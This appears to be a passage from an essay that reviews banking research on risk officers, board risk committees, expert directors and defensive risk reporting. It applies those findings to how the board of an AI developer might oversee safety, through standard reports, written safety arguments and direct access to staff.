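*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) examined 72 listed US bank holding companies (companies that own banks), which together held 78% of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007. It scored how strong and independent each company's risk managers were for each year from 1994 to 2009.

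The score combined six facts. Four concerned the chief risk officer: whether the company had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the board's risk committee had an independent director with financial experience and whether the committee met more often than average. A statistical method set the weights, so the researchers didn't have to decide which facts mattered most.

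Tail risk is the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 13 days. Companies with higher scores before the 2008 crisis had lower tail risk during it, as well as fewer bad loans and better returns. A company that scored one standard deviation higher than another, a fairly ordinary difference, had about 11% less tail risk.

Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, the same difference in score went with 5% to 13% less tail risk, depending on the method. The average company's shares fell by 4.7% on its worst days, so a 13% reduction would bring that to about 4.1%. That reduction is useful, but a strong risk officer was not enough to keep a bank out of trouble.

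The officer may not have caused the improvement. A cautious bank might appoint a powerful risk officer and also avoid dangerous loans. It would do well in a crisis even if the officer did nothing. Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence for this. Banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management in the following years, and didn't strengthen it more than other banks did.

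The researchers also compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of a permanently cautious culture, but not of a change in attitude that leads a bank to hire a better risk officer and cut its risks in the same year. Further tests suggested that such changes couldn't explain the whole result, though the researchers acknowledged that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

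### When the law required a committee

A change in US law allowed a better test of cause and effect. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed bank holding companies with at least $10 billion of assets to have a risk committee on the board. Those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer. Some companies already had both, while others added them only because they had to.

*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used this difference to study 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. Suppose, with invented figures, that a measure of risk fell from 30 to 24 at banks that had to add a committee, and from 28 to 22 at banks that already had one. Both groups fell by 6 points, so the new committees would have had no measurable effect. The researchers also compared banks just above the size thresholds with banks just below them.

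Neither method showed that the committees reduced risk, and one gave weak evidence that chief risk officers increased it. Risk fell across the industry after the law passed, but the researchers couldn't attribute the drop to the committees or the officers.

These results don't necessarily contradict the earlier study. Ellul and Yerramilli measured how senior and well paid the risk officer was, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues mainly tested whether having a committee or an officer mattered. A bank that appoints a committee to satisfy the law may give it little to do. A board that trusts its controls may also reasonably decide to take more risk, so a committee could work well without reducing risk.

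The second study suggests that the board committees promised in the White House Accord may not reduce risk on their own. *Risk governance*, another study of US bank holding companies, offers some support for giving boards more specific work. It found that companies whose boards adopted practices for setting risk appetite performed significantly better afterwards, though this is also a correlation.

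### Whether experts make safer directors

A company may not be able to replace these questions and procedures by appointing directors who understand the technology. Banks have not found it easy to appoint outside directors with banking experience. *Boards of Banks* (Ferreira, Kirchmaier and colleagues, 2025) covers the careers of 32,054 directors at 1,589 listed banks around the world. At the median bank, only one outside director in seven had ever been a manager at a bank. In the US the proportion was 17% in 2020, compared with 24% elsewhere.

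People with banking experience already held more board seats than others, which suggests there weren't enough of them. An AI developer would probably have even more trouble finding qualified directors, because many of the people who understand its models work for the company or its competitors.

Expert directors may not make a company more cautious either. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, found that US banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2008 crisis. These banks performed slightly better before the crisis and much worse during it.

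An earlier draft, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (2010), describes the method. It covered between 193 and 322 US financial institutions a year from 2003 to 2008, each with more than $1 billion in assets. A financial expert was an independent director who worked at a financial institution, had a finance job at another company, taught finance or a related subject, or invested professionally. Experts made up 22% of independent directors in 2003 and 27% in 2008. About a quarter of the institutions had no experts.

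In a summary of the research, Minton and colleagues (2011) suggest two reasons for the result. Experts may feel more comfortable with complicated investments. They may also understand better than other directors that shareholders keep the gains from a risky bet, while lenders and the government bear part of the losses.

The second reason could apply strongly to an AI developer. A director who understands the technology might still vote to release a more capable model if it would earn billions for shareholders while most of the possible harm would fall on the public. Technical knowledge helps directors judge how large a risk is, but they also have to decide whether the company should impose that risk on other people.

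This study has the same weakness as the one on risk officers. Banks that wanted to take risks might have recruited financial experts to help them do it. The researchers found no sign that powerful chief executives were choosing experts to approve their plans, but they couldn't rule out that the riskiest banks would have done even worse without the experts.

Other studies disagree about experts:

| Study | Banks | Result where boards had more financial or banking expertise |
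|---|---|---|
| Fernandes and Fich (2009) | 398 in the US | Better share returns in the crisis, fewer failures, smaller bailouts |
| Mateus | 72 in Europe | Better performance in the crisis |
| Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015), in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking* | 200 German cooperatives | More risk and no better performance |

The studies may disagree partly because they define expertise differently. Minton and colleagues included finance professors and accountants among their experts. They report that Fernandes and Fich instead counted years of banking experience. Somebody who has worked through a banking crisis may well behave differently from somebody who has taught about one. For an AI developer, this might favour a director who has had to shut down a failing system over one who has only built successful ones, although none of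 these studies tested that.

### The case for a fixed form

A fixed format makes some kinds of misleading report harder to write, even if neither committees nor experts reliably help.

Suppose the invented developer runs ten safety tests, and each result is equally likely to get better or worse in a quarter, independently of the others. The chance that all ten get worse is 1 in 1,024. Managers who can choose a new chart for every meeting will therefore almost always have an improvement to show. If they must report the same ten tests in the same order, directors will see the bad results too.

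A standard report also makes omissions easier to notice. A director who sees a blank space beside "longest time from detection to the board" can ask why it is blank, but might not notice if a slide presentation left the figure out. This works only for lines that somebody thought to include, so a page with no line for Anthropic's contractors would have looked complete.

Old pages also show what directors knew and when. This protects managers who gave a clear warning, because directors can't later complain that nobody told them. It also gives everyone a reason to think about how the page will look in court.

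### When the report protects its authors

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, has warned about this motive for more than twenty years. In *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004), he distinguishes between primary and secondary risks. For an auditor, the primary risk is that a company's accounts are wrong, and the secondary risk is that the auditor loses money or reputation as a result. Power argues that professionals and organisations increasingly spend their time on secondary risks.

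This can be rational for each person and still leave everyone worse off. Power gives the example of university references, which became blander as their writers tried to avoid blame. Employers then learned less from them and hired consultants to investigate applicants. Power predicted that reports on companies' internal controls would also settle into a standard form with "defensive, uninformative wording".

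Suppose an engineer writes in a risk report, "The filter does not cover two research tools, and we don't know everyone who uses them." The lawyers and the communications team then change this to "Coverage remains high, with limited exceptions under review." The second version would be less awkward in a lawsuit, but a director who read it wouldn't know to ask who was using the tools.

*The risk management of nothing* (Power, 2009) extended the criticism after the financial crisis. It argued that companies had designed their risk management around records an auditor could follow, when they should have examined how their risks were connected to other people's. They had also treated risk appetite too much as a matter of measurement and thought too little about values. At worst, this provided only an illusion of security.

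Even if everybody is honest, directors may start to skim the report page after eight quarters with every line inside its limit. They might spend ten minutes on it and sincerely believe that they have overseen the company's risks.

Power's argument is persuasive about motives, but it doesn't mean boards should do without reports. If managers could describe risks however they liked, they would have more room for defensive wording. *Artefacts of risk management*, a later work by Power, describes people who sometimes resist the pressure to make everything auditable and sometimes give in to it. A board can make resistance easier by thanking managers for bad news and asking about the harm before asking about the company's reputation.

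Power recommends experimenting and imagining alternatives, and the invented developer's committee could do this once a year. The head of safety would give it a page clearly marked as an exercise, with three planted faults, such as a changed test, a missing group of users and a fall in incidents caused by less monitoring. If the directors found only one, they would know they had been reading too trustingly.

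The committee should also keep the page from getting longer. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* describes how auditing requirements keep expanding despite widespread criticism. Each addition usually seems reasonable by itself. If managers had to propose a line to remove whenever they added one, directors would at least have to discuss which lines they use.

### Alternatives to a standard report

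A standard page may measure the wrong thing, which is one of its worst faults, and specialist directors can correct this. Someone who has run evaluations might notice that a model had too little time on a test. But specialists still depend on managers for information, so they can't easily find a risk that managers have left out. Other directors may also defer to them, in which case a board with one specialist would be relying on one person's judgement on technical questions.

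The page shows a score of 41 and a limit of 50, but not the reason 50 is safe. In a full written argument for safety, staff would have to set out each step from the test result to the conclusion, along with the evidence and what would prove them wrong. Directors without technical training can follow some of those steps and ask outside reviewers to challenge the rest.

The drawback of a full written argument is that its writers usually want the board to agree with them. A good writer can make a weak case sound convincing, and one bad assumption can go unnoticed among fifty sound ones in a long document. Directors would also find it harder to compare two 100-page arguments than two figures on the same line. They probably need the full argument when they approve a new kind of model or raise a limit, and a page of figures between those decisions to show whether the argument's assumptions still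 hold.

Direct access to staff helps most with omissions and defensive wording. An engineer can tell a director about a research tool that is missing from the register, or explain what a sentence meant before the lawyers edited it. Directors can also hear about a problem weeks before the next report.

Directors may still hear an unrepresentative range of views from staff. If managers choose whom directors meet, the directors will mostly meet people who are happy with the company, while an open invitation may attract those with a grievance. The committee could instead meet six randomly chosen people from the training and safety teams each quarter. If 25% of the staff on those teams knew about a serious problem, there would be about an 82% chance (1 − 0.75⁶) that at least one of the six did, though that person would still have to be willing to mention it.

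Directors must also avoid giving instructions in these conversations. An engineer who hears a director wonder aloud whether a run should continue might reasonably take it as an order, leaving it unclear who is in charge. A director with a concern should take it to the committee, which can ask the head of safety about it and record the answer.
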